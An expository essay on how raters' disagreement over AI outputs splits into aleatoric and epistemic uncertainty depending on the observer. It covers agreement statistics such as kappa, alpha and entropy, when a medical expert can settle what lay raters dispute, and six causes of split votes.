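# When experts can settle what lay raters dispute: how aleatoric uncertainty depends on the observer

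## Labels, disagreement and the two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when no further information would remove it, as with the next toss of a fair coin, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge that somebody could supply. The distinction matters for evaluating AI systems, because much of that work relies on human judgments, and people often disagree. Paying someone better informed to look again may be worthwhile if a disagreement is epistemic, but only adds another opinion if it is aleatoric.

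Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it is safe to take ibuprofen for a few days with a common blood-pressure drug. Ten people without medical training judge whether the advice is safe, and they split five to five. Their votes don't show whether an expert could settle the question. A doctor might settle it in a minute, because medical textbooks cover the interaction and the ten readers had never seen them. Or the doctor might say that the answer depends on the patient's kidneys, which the question never mentioned, and a second doctor might reach the opposite conclusion.

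### Who labels AI outputs

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for rating AI outputs. An item is one thing to be judged, here an AI output with instructions for rating it and a list of permitted answers. A rater either grades a single output ("is this helpful?") or picks the better of two. Several people rate each item, and the evaluators merge their ratings into one "gold" label, which they then treat as the truth. The raters can be ordinary users of the system or professionals such as licensed radiologists. A lay rater has no specialist training in the subject of the item, while an expert does. A crowd is a group of many lay raters. An item is contested for a group when its members label it differently.

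Crowd labels are cheap. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, paid workers $0.60 an item, or $12 to $18 an hour, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain each judgment in writing. Forty-eight workers labelled 122 items, each at least ten times. At that rate, ten opinions on the ibuprofen answer would cost $6. Doctors charge more, and there are far fewer of them. Evaluators therefore give much of the bulk labelling to a large language model (an "LLM judge") and try to reserve experts for escalation, meaning the items that the cheaper raters or the model pass on. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, starts from the premise that experts should label only the items where the judge is least sure. Escalating an item is worthwhile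 only if the expert has something to add, and even then it depends on the cost.

### Measuring a split vote

The majority vote is the label that most raters chose. A seven-to-three vote for "safe" and a ten-to-nothing vote both give the label "safe", so the majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. A five-to-five vote has no majority, so the evaluator needs a rule for ties.

One remedy is to report the majority's share as well. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) points out a drawback: the share ignores how the remaining votes fall. With four permitted labels, splits of 5–5–0–0 and 5–2–2–1 both have a largest share of one half, though the second crowd is much more scattered. Entropy picks up the difference. In the version scaled from 0 to 1, which *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) applies to votes on images, it is

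H = −(1 / log K) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where K is the number of permitted labels and pᵢ is the share of raters who chose label i. Unanimity gives 0 and an even spread over all labels gives 1. The 5–5–0–0 split scores 0.50 and the 5–2–2–1 split 0.88. For ten raters and two labels the values run as follows.

| Split of ten votes | Majority's share | Entropy | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
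| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 80% |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 53% |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 44% |

Normalized entropy rises quickly as votes become more evenly split, and a 7–3 vote is already near the maximum. It also depends on the list of labels: adding a third option, "cannot tell", that nobody uses lowers the entropy of a 5–5 split from 1.00 to 0.63. This makes entropies hard to compare across studies with different label lists.

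The last column of the table is percent agreement. For two raters, this is the share of items on which they give the same label; for more than two, it is the share of rater pairs whose labels match. Even the 5–5 vote has 44% agreement, because the raters within each camp agree with one another. Two raters who toss coins to choose between two labels will agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures are meant to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

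Cohen's kappa does it for two raters:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater kept to their own label frequencies but assigned the labels without regard to the items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six, so Po is 0.60. Meg used the label 1 twice and Owen used it four times. By chance they would both choose 1 on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the items and both choose 0 on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which makes Pe 0.56. Kappa is then 0.04 / 0.44, or about 0.09, so their 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

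Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. It averages the share of agreeing pairs over all items and calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels. Say ten raters judge four chatbot answers and the votes for "safe" are 10, 9, 5 and 0. The shares of agreeing pairs are 1.00, 0.80, 0.44 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.81. Of the 40 votes, 24 were "safe", so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.29 / 0.48, or 0.61. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) explain in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* that Fleiss generalised Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the raters' labels. The name "kappa" is therefore slightly misleading, since Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own labels. On Meg and Owen's data, the Fleiss formula gives 0.05 instead of 0.09.

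Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements. It is defined as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Meg and Owen differ on 4 items in 10, so Do is 0.40. Two labels drawn at random without replacement from their combined twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s) differ with probability 0.442, so De is 0.442 and alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095. Cohen's kappa is slightly lower for the same labels, at 0.091, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, equates the two for two raters and complete data. On large complete datasets, alpha approaches Fleiss' kappa.

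The choice between alpha and Fleiss' kappa matters more when ratings are missing, which often happens because busy specialists each grade only some of the items. Fleiss' kappa has to drop every item with a missing rating. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the ratings at random in three simulated datasets, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% each time.

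Entropy can be calculated for a single item, such as the ibuprofen answer. Kappa and alpha describe a group of raters over a whole set of items, so they can't be calculated for that answer alone.

### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this with two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided from each eye whether the dog should breed. Both approved 52 dogs and both rejected one, so they agreed on 88% of the dogs. But the first examiner approved 58 dogs and the second approved 53, and at those rates they would agree on 86% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.18.

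The same team then rearranged the figures so that the examiners agreed on 27 yeses and 26 noes, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged. Agreement was still 88%, but chance agreement fell to 50% and kappa rose to 0.77.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which eyes to fail. At least one examiner failed eight of the real left eyes, but both failed only one of those eight. The 0.18 is therefore important for catching diseased dogs, while the 88% is more useful for judging how often a second examiner would change the outcome. A skewed set of labels doesn't necessarily make kappa low. On the right eyes, the examiners also passed about nine dogs in ten, but they disagreed on only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91.

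Labels for AI outputs are often skewed in this way. In safety evaluations almost every label can be "no", and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for that reason. Suppose two doctors each flag 20 of 1,000 chatbot answers as dangerous, and ten of those answers are the same. The doctors agree on 98% of the answers, but their kappa is only 0.49. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong, so the doctors' kappa is too low. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with all such cut-offs because the coefficients depend on how frequent each label is, and they doubt that values from different studies can always be compared. Comparing an expert kappa with a crowd kappa raises the same problem. If the experts call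 nearly everything fine while the crowd uses both labels freely, the experts can agree more often than the crowd and still have a lower kappa.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

None of these measures shows why raters differ. The standard vocabulary for that comes from Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* compares asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases. A dictionary ends the doubt about the word, so that doubt is epistemic. The doubt about the toss is aleatoric, because even the best model of the coin can offer only probabilities.

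*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines the two kinds of uncertainty statistically. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the outcome Y given the observation x, written Var(Y|x), or the entropy when Y is a category. All other uncertainty in the prediction is epistemic. For a fair coin coded 0 and 1, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, however well one knows the coin. For "kichwa", aleatoric uncertainty is zero because only one of the two translations is correct, so the person's doubt is entirely epistemic. The two kinds can also occur together. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be unsure of that estimate because of a lack of data.

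In Lail's experiment, a language model predicted the rolls of 500 simulated three-sided dice from verbal descriptions, and a statistical model then updated those predictions with actual rolls. As rolls came in, the estimated epistemic part of the uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric part stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

To apply this to the ten votes, we have to define Y. Lail takes Y to be the label that a randomly chosen member of the rater pool would give. Under this definition, a 5–5 split is strong evidence of aleatoric uncertainty, and more votes from the same pool will only estimate the split more precisely. But the user who asked about ibuprofen wants to know whether the advice is safe, which is a different Y. Ten people who know no Swahili might well split 5–5 on the meaning of "kichwa". The entropy of their vote would be 1, the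 highest possible, even though there is no aleatoric uncertainty about what the word means. High vote entropy alone is therefore not a reason to call an item irreducibly ambiguous, and whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on who is asking and what that person can find out.

### Disagreement between raters and doubt within a rater

A 5–5 vote can come about in two different ways. Five raters may be certain that the advice is safe and the other five certain that it is not, or all ten may have no idea and guess. Ten guessers will split exactly 5–5 about a quarter of the time, and anywhere from 4–6 to 6–4 about two-thirds of the time.

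Let p be the probability that a given rater would say "safe" if asked afresh. The variance of a randomly chosen rater's vote is then the average of p(1 − p) over the raters, which measures the doubt within them, plus the variance of p across raters, which measures the disagreement between them. The sum is 0 + 0.25 for the certain raters and 0.25 + 0 for the guessers. Lail gives the same split for numerical scores, adds a third term for ignorance about the pool's average, and notes that the first two terms can't be separated with a single label per rater and item. Lail counts both as aleatoric and needs only their sum. Anyone deciding whether to call a doctor would want to know each one separately, because ten people guessing about a drug plainly don't know the answer, while two confident camps may have read the question differently.

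The most direct test is to ask the same people again. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators scored 60 images each a second time. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788 on average, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. Five people is a small sample, but a fair part of the apparent disagreement between annotators came from individuals scoring the same images differently the second time.

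An easier test is to let raters express doubt when they vote. Jiang and colleagues allowed their workers to tick several labels if they felt uncertain, and 83% of the responses still had only one. They concluded that most of the variation lay between individuals. That figure may overstate how sure people were. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite survey research showing that people given a select-all list tend to take the first plausible option and stop thinking. For each image of a handwritten numeral, their own raters had to answer yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of raters were unsure about at least one digit for ordinary numerals, compared with 42% for numerals that a model had generated to be ambiguous.

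Another option is to ask each rater for probabilities, as *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) proposes. Ten guessers would then each write 50/50, and the certain raters would write 100/0 or 0/100. The two crowds have the same average, so the evaluator has to keep the individual answers to tell them apart. Pavlovic and colleagues avoid numbers because people are poorly calibrated when asked for them.

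Forcing raters to choose a single answer can lead researchers to select a worse LLM judge. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one, and that people and LLM judges may resolve such cases differently. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The model that scored best when validated the usual way, against forced choices, performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for raters who would accept either answer.

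*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures on confidence. Five raters judged each of 225 sentence pairs and rated their own confidence from 1 to 6. Mean confidence was 5.39 on the 105 pairs where all five agreed and 4.67 on the 39 pairs that split three to two. Confidence was lower where raters disagreed, but by less than one point, and Riedler and colleagues read the split cases as possible "confidently held competing interpretations". Their sentences describe everyday scenes, where no specialist knows more than anyone else. The same pattern would be weaker evidence for that reading if the question were about drugs. High confidence on both sides would make it unlikely that the ten raters were guessing, but five of them might still share a mistaken belief about ibuprofen that a doctor could correct.

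## Why irreducible uncertainty depends on who is observing

Structural engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that a bridge will fail. They have to allow for gusts of wind, uneven steel and gaps in their own data, and decide which of these deserves more study. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' usual word for aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no way to reduce it. They defend this distinction as practical because it shows which uncertainties might shrink.

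Under this definition, the doubt about "kichwa" is epistemic for somebody who has heard of Swahili dictionaries and aleatory for somebody who hasn't. When the task is to check AI outputs, this counts too much doubt as aleatory, because a doctor can still help a rater who never thought of calling one. It is safer to classify doubt by what observers could find out with the means they have, whether or not they have thought of using them.

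### The argument, premise by premise

With that change, the argument runs as follows.

1. Uncertainty is aleatoric for an observer who cannot reduce it.
2. Whether an observer can reduce it depends on the information they have, their skill in using it and the inquiries they may make.
3. Observers differ in all of these.
4. So the same uncertainty can be aleatoric for one observer and epistemic for another.

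The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman support with an example of two groups of points on a graph. If a learner knows only one feature of each point, the groups overlap, and inside the overlap even a perfect model can only give probabilities. A second feature separates the groups and removes the uncertainty. They conclude that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is absolute, because both depend on the inputs, outcomes and models under consideration. They add that extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. For the ibuprofen answer, the missing feature might be the user's kidney function. A doctor who knows the user's kidney function still needs to know how it affects the risk.

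In earthquake forecasting, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift when only the model changes. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US expert panel compares two models of earthquake hazard at a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events that strike a region at a constant rate. The other represents individual faults, each with an unknown position, size and stress. Geologists know little about those faults, so both models give roughly the same total uncertainty and the same average hazard. But the epistemic share is much larger in the model with faults, because people could find out where a fault is.

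Premise 3 needs little defense, though observers differ in more than training. Suppose medical textbooks allow ibuprofen with the blood-pressure drug if the user's kidneys are healthy and advise against it if they aren't. The table shows what different observers would still be unsure about.

| Observer | Permitted inquiry | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | Reading the chatbot's answer | What the textbooks advise, and the state of the user's kidneys |
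| Lay rater | An hour with a medical reference site | The user's kidneys, if the rater understands the site |
| Doctor | Reading the chatbot's answer | The user's kidneys |
| Doctor | A blood test | Whatever the test can't predict |

A lay rater with an hour to read may learn what a doctor already knows about the question. A study that forbids lay raters to look anything up should therefore find more disagreements that an expert can settle than a study that lets them search.

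The label is still not a matter of taste, because once we specify the observer and the permitted inquiry, it is a question of fact whether that inquiry would reduce the uncertainty, and by how much.

### How much doubt an expert removes

Let X be the item as everyone sees it, Y the correct label, and Z whatever only the expert sees or knows. Z includes training as well as facts about the case: two people may look at the same X-ray, and only the radiologist recognises the pattern. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average doubt about Y for someone who knows only X. The doubt that Z removes is then

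H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z) = I(Y;Z|X)

where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between Y and Z for someone who already knows X. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, apply the same formula to language models, with extra context such as a user's clarification in the place of Z. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the doubt about a fair coin toss is 1 bit.

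Say a lay rater reads a batch of chatbot answers about drug combinations, and each looks as likely to be safe as unsafe. The rater's doubt is 1 bit per answer. A doctor can sort the same batch into two equal piles, one in which 95% of the answers are safe and one in which only 5% are. For an answer in either pile, the doctor's doubt is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits

so the doctor's knowledge is worth 0.714 bits per answer. All of the original bit is aleatoric for a lay rater who has to decide alone. For one who may ask the doctor, 0.714 bits of it are epistemic, and the other 0.286 bits remain until somebody finds a further source of information, such as a blood test.

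Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the "experiment apparatus available". Hou and colleagues (2024) measured how far a language model's uncertainty falls when somebody clarifies an ambiguous question, and called that reduction aleatoric because it comes from the question, not the model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object on this basis that asking the user would remove the uncertainty. By the argument above, both descriptions can be right, because the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that must answer at once and epistemic for one that may ask the user.

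Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that mutual information equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is never negative. So, on average, extra knowledge can't leave the expert with more doubt than the lay rater. This holds only if the expert knows everything the lay rater knows and turns that knowledge into correct probabilities. A neighbour who knows that the user has only one kidney could be better placed than a doctor who doesn't, and an overconfident doctor could do worse than the formula implies.

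### When knowing more means doubting more

An ideal expert is guaranteed to be no more uncertain than a lay rater on average, but can be more uncertain about a particular case. Suppose five of 100 chatbot answers about painkillers are dangerous. A lay rater can't tell them apart and puts the chance of danger at 5% for every answer, which is 0.286 bits of uncertainty each. A doctor notices a possible drug interaction in ten of the answers and can rule out danger in the other 90. All five dangerous answers are among the ten, so the doctor puts the chance of danger at 50% for each of the ten. The doctor's average uncertainty is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 bits, about a third of the lay rater's. But for each of the ten answers with a possible interaction, the doctor has 1 bit of uncertainty, compared with the lay rater's 0.286 bits.

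Ten lay raters who each put the danger at 5% would all vote "safe". Their vote would have zero entropy on exactly the answers the doctor finds hardest, so an evaluator who consulted doctors only about split votes would miss all five dangerous answers.

Whether the doctor is worse off on those ten answers depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty as the loss a person expects from their best available action. This expected loss is the entropy if the action is to state probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic, and the variance if the action is to guess a number and the penalty is the squared error. People making different decisions may therefore need different measures of uncertainty.

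Suppose the evaluator has to publish or block each of the 100 answers. Publishing a dangerous answer incurs a loss of 100 units, and blocking a safe one incurs a loss of 1. At a 5% chance of danger, the expected loss is 5 for publishing and 0.95 for blocking, so an evaluator without a doctor blocks everything. With the doctor's help, the evaluator publishes the 90 harmless answers with no loss and blocks the ten doubtful ones at an expected loss of 0.5 each. For those ten, the doctor's help more than triples the evaluator's entropy about whether each answer is dangerous, but nearly halves the expected loss.

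### More votes from the crowd, or a different source

An evaluator could also try to settle the ibuprofen question by collecting more lay votes. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that more data of the same kind can be useless even when a single observation from a different source would remove all doubt.

The proof defines irreducible epistemic uncertainty relative to an acquisition class, which is the set of permitted plans for collecting further observations, including the plan of collecting nothing. The irreducible epistemic uncertainty is the lowest average level that any plan in the class can approach, with no limit on the budget. Adding plans to the class can lower this level but never raise it.

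Young then sets up a world with two regions and a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region 0, every label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. In region 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

The training data have the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1, so they carry no information about J. The label to predict is J itself, so even a million training labels leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about it. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric in the standard decomposition, because anyone who knew J would know the label. A single observation from region 1 reveals J and removes all of the uncertainty.

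This creates a conflict between two common ways of treating epistemic uncertainty. Many researchers measure it as the mutual information between the hidden state and the label, which is 1 bit in this case. Many also define it as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, which here is zero. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both. Young also argues that defending them by reading "reducible" as reducible in principle, by some data or other, concedes the point, because "some data or other" is a wider acquisition class. In practice, many systems follow the narrow reading, since they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source.

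The result is a division into three kinds of uncertainty:

- **Aleatoric** uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden state.
- **Sample-reducible** uncertainty yields to more data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible** uncertainty yields only to data from a different source.

Young writes about training data, not raters, so applying the account to raters is an inference. More votes from the same crowd are more data from the same source, while an expert's judgment comes from a different mechanism. If nobody in the crowd knows anything about the two drugs, their votes resemble the coin tosses in region 0, and the uncertainty about ibuprofen is mechanism-reducible.

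Real crowds are rarely that ignorant. If each lay rater had even a 51% chance of being right and made mistakes independently, the majority of 10,000 votes would be right about 98% of the time. The doubt would then be sample-reducible, but at the 60 cents per judgment that Jiang and colleagues paid, the votes would cost $6,000, an absurd price for one answer. Independence is also a strong assumption. If most raters believe that any medicine sold without a prescription is harmless, adding more raters will only make a wrong majority more likely.

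Young also considers the case where the better source is itself unreliable. Suppose each label in region 1 comes from an expert who matches J nine times in ten, and the task is to predict the next expert's label. Of the 1 bit of uncertainty, 0.469 bits are aleatoric because the next expert may err. The other 0.531 bits are uncertainty about J. One expert label cuts this part to 0.211 bits, and by Young's bound ten labels leave less than 0.01. These figures again assume independent errors, which experts who trained on the same textbook may not make.

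The same-source data may also contain a few useful observations. Suppose one rater in a thousand is a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time, the evaluator knows who the pharmacists are, and everyone else guesses. Young's formula for mixed sources shows that 780 votes would still leave, on average, at least a quarter of the doubt about J, so the evaluator would do better to find a pharmacist and ask.

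Agreement among observers with the same information can be misleading too. Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on the version with 10% errors. Researchers often use the disagreement between such networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty. During training, this disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.531. The networks agreed because they had all learned to predict 50/50, the best they could do with their data. Similarly, ten lay raters who all honestly report even odds agree perfectly, but a doctor could still tell them something they don't know.

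Another of Young's examples uses two independent fair coins, J and Y, so knowing J doesn't help predict Y. A sensor then reports whether the coins match. The odds on Y are still fifty-fifty, but anyone who also learned J could now work out Y. The report hasn't reduced the uncertainty about Y, but it has changed all of it from aleatoric to epistemic. Similarly, the doctor who says that the answer depends on the user's kidneys may leave the odds unchanged while identifying the blood test that would settle the question.

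### Randomness that nobody can remove

Some uncertainty seems to be irreducible for everyone. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept that whether uncertainty is reducible often depends on the model. A die roll, for instance, is predictable for someone with enough microscopic detail. But in standard quantum mechanics, when an atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model could predict it. They therefore separate practical irreducibility, which is relative to a model, from fundamental irreducibility, which belongs to the theory.

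Quantum events limit the argument but don't refute it. The conclusion was that irreducible uncertainty *can* differ between observers, and with quantum events it doesn't, because the uncertainty remains in every acquisition class. Few judgments of AI outputs depend on such events, and whether an answer about ibuprofen matches the medical evidence certainly doesn't.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, go further and reject the first premise. They treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study, unchanged by how much data engineers collect, and only epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. In their example, a structure has a mean strength of 50 (standard deviation 10), a mean load of 20 (standard deviation 4) and a 0.27% chance of failure.

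Their own formula shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an engineer tested the finished structure and found that its strength was exactly 50. Only the load would still vary, and the chance of failure would drop to about 3 in 100 trillion. If the test gave a strength of 25, the chance would rise to 11%. The standard deviation of 10 describes a population of similar structures, and more records from that population won't shrink it, but testing this structure would remove the uncertainty about its strength. Li and colleagues are right that the spread of the population doesn't depend on what anyone knows, but an engineer deciding whether to close a particular bridge needs to know how likely that bridge is to fail.

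### Whether a relative label is any use

If the label changes with the model, a decision that rests on the label may change for no good reason. The earthquake panel objected for this reason to planners using the median of the hazard estimates, because the median moves with the amount of uncertainty that analysts choose to class as epistemic, while the mean hardly moves. The panel also noted that a rational gambler should make the same bet before a coin is flipped, when all the uncertainty is aleatory, and after it has landed unseen, when all of it is epistemic. PNNL, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, records a similar view among risk analysts, that ambiguity about the category is unimportant if it doesn't affect what decision-makers learn from a study.

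The coin argument works for a gambler who can only bet. Suppose the gambler can also pay 10 cents to look at the coin before making an even bet of one dollar. Looking before the flip wastes the 10 cents, because there is no result to see yet. After the flip, looking guarantees that the gambler wins the dollar, for a profit of 90 cents, whereas betting without looking has an expected gain of zero. The distinction therefore matters whenever one of the options is to find out more, such as by escalating an item to an expert.

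The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) draws the same practical conclusion for decisions that rely on sensors. If epistemic uncertainty makes a decision hard, further research or intelligence may be worth getting first, if there is time and the cost is acceptable. If the uncertainty is aleatory, the main remedy is to switch to a more reliable or an independent means of detection, so even this "aleatory" uncertainty depends on the sensor in use.

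Stating the acquisition class also addresses the panel's worry about arbitrary choices. An evaluator choosing between more crowd votes and a doctor can't define "reducible" at will, because the budget and the supply of doctors determine what is possible.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on one another. Suppose a chatbot gives the same ibuprofen advice to 100 users, and the evaluator sees a 50% chance that it is unsafe for any one of them. If the evaluator is unsure about each user's kidneys, and these vary independently, about 50 users are at risk, and almost certainly between 35 and 65. If the evaluator is unsure what the textbooks advise for everybody, either all 100 are at risk or none are. The expected number at risk is 50 in both cases, but one call to a doctor can settle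 what the textbooks advise, while checking the users' kidneys would take 100 blood tests.

### Whether to drop the two words

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the aleatoric–epistemic distinction with one between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, both defined in terms of a loss function, a learning method and a policy for acquiring data. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for the noise in training data, the noise in test data and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, even though these can differ.

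Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about chatbots and show how far existing definitions conflict. In one example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two: the outcome is certain to be "yes", or it is certain to be "no". Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree would put it at its maximum, while those who count the remaining possibilities would put it close to zero. In another example, someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. The resulting error is irreducible for anyone committed to straight lines, but anyone who may try a curve can reduce it.

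They also report that the usual estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can be almost interchangeable. Other researchers tested many methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates, where 1 means both rank the items identically.

In conversation, the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, a chatbot can reduce the uncertainty about which country they mean only if it can ask a follow-up question before answering. Applying an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Kirchhof and colleagues say this uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions, then aleatoric, and then epistemic again if it finds another question to ask. They conclude that the choice of label is ultimately subjective.

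The straight-line and Harry Potter examples do not require that conclusion. In both, the label changes because what the observer may do to find out has changed, and specifying this fixes the label. The example with two remaining possibilities is harder because it concerns how to measure epistemic uncertainty, and specifying the observer doesn't settle that. For deciding whether to consult an expert, how much the possibilities disagree is a more useful measure than how many remain. A lay rater who knows that the advice is either safe for everyone or unsafe for everyone, and thinks the two equally likely, can gain a full bit of information from a doctor, even though only two possibilities remain.

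The replacement that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose keeps most of what the argument about observers needs. Their acquisition policy plays much the same role as Young's acquisition class, their learning method corresponds to the observer's skill, and their loss function adds what is at stake. They would stop using "aleatoric" and "epistemic" without such details. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms still roughly convey what a researcher intends, but ask researchers who use them to say exactly what they mean. For a contested AI output, that means saying who is uncertain and what they may do about it. Researchers can then test the claim. If a disagreement is said to be aleatoric for doctors who see only the question and the answer, researchers can show both to several doctors and compare their independent judgments.

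## Why raters disagree, and which causes an expert removes

When lay raters disagree about an AI answer, showing it to doctors helps only if the disagreement is over something doctors know. Raters can disagree for at least six reasons, and expert knowledge removes only some of them.

### Six causes of a split vote

The simplest cause is carelessness. For example, an AI summary of a lease gives the rent as $1,500 instead of $1,050, and some raters skim past the mistake. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. The researchers mostly blamed such errors on fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text from its keywords. Adding raters is a good remedy. If each rater independently misses the wrong rent one time in ten, a majority of three will miss it 2.8% of the time and a majority of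 five 0.9%. A property lawyer would also catch the mistake, but so would anyone who read both documents carefully.

Raters may also lack context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot, "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness suits many people but not those with certain health conditions, so raters who imagine different users will grade it differently. A cardiologist would know to ask about the user's blood pressure, but couldn't tell what it was from the question.

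Malaviya and colleagues had language models invent such details and showed them to some of their raters. For each of three pairs of chatbots, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. When raters saw the details, the share of judgments that matched the majority rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, but none of the rises was statistically significant. When the chatbots also received the details before answering, one of the three rises (8.7 points) was significant. Missing context seems to have caused only a modest part of the disagreement.

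Missing skill is different because the rater has everything needed but can't use it. Suppose an AI writes code that stores passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can crack quickly. The code runs without errors, and a rater who can't program won't see the problem however long they look, but a security engineer will see it at once. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of labelling problems: raters who ignore instructions, unclear instructions, data with too little information, personal values, and raters from the wrong population (such as an AI model standing in for people whose preferences the researchers want). None of these quite fits a careful rater who has clear instructions and complete data but doesn't know the subject, which is where an expert helps most.

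Raters who know the same things can still disagree when a rule is unclear. Suppose an AI system that tags names in news stories marks "Berlin" as a place in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses this phrase to show that raters may reasonably choose "location" or "organization" if nobody has told them how to label a city's name when it refers to a government. A linguist can explain both readings, but the developers have to say which one they want.

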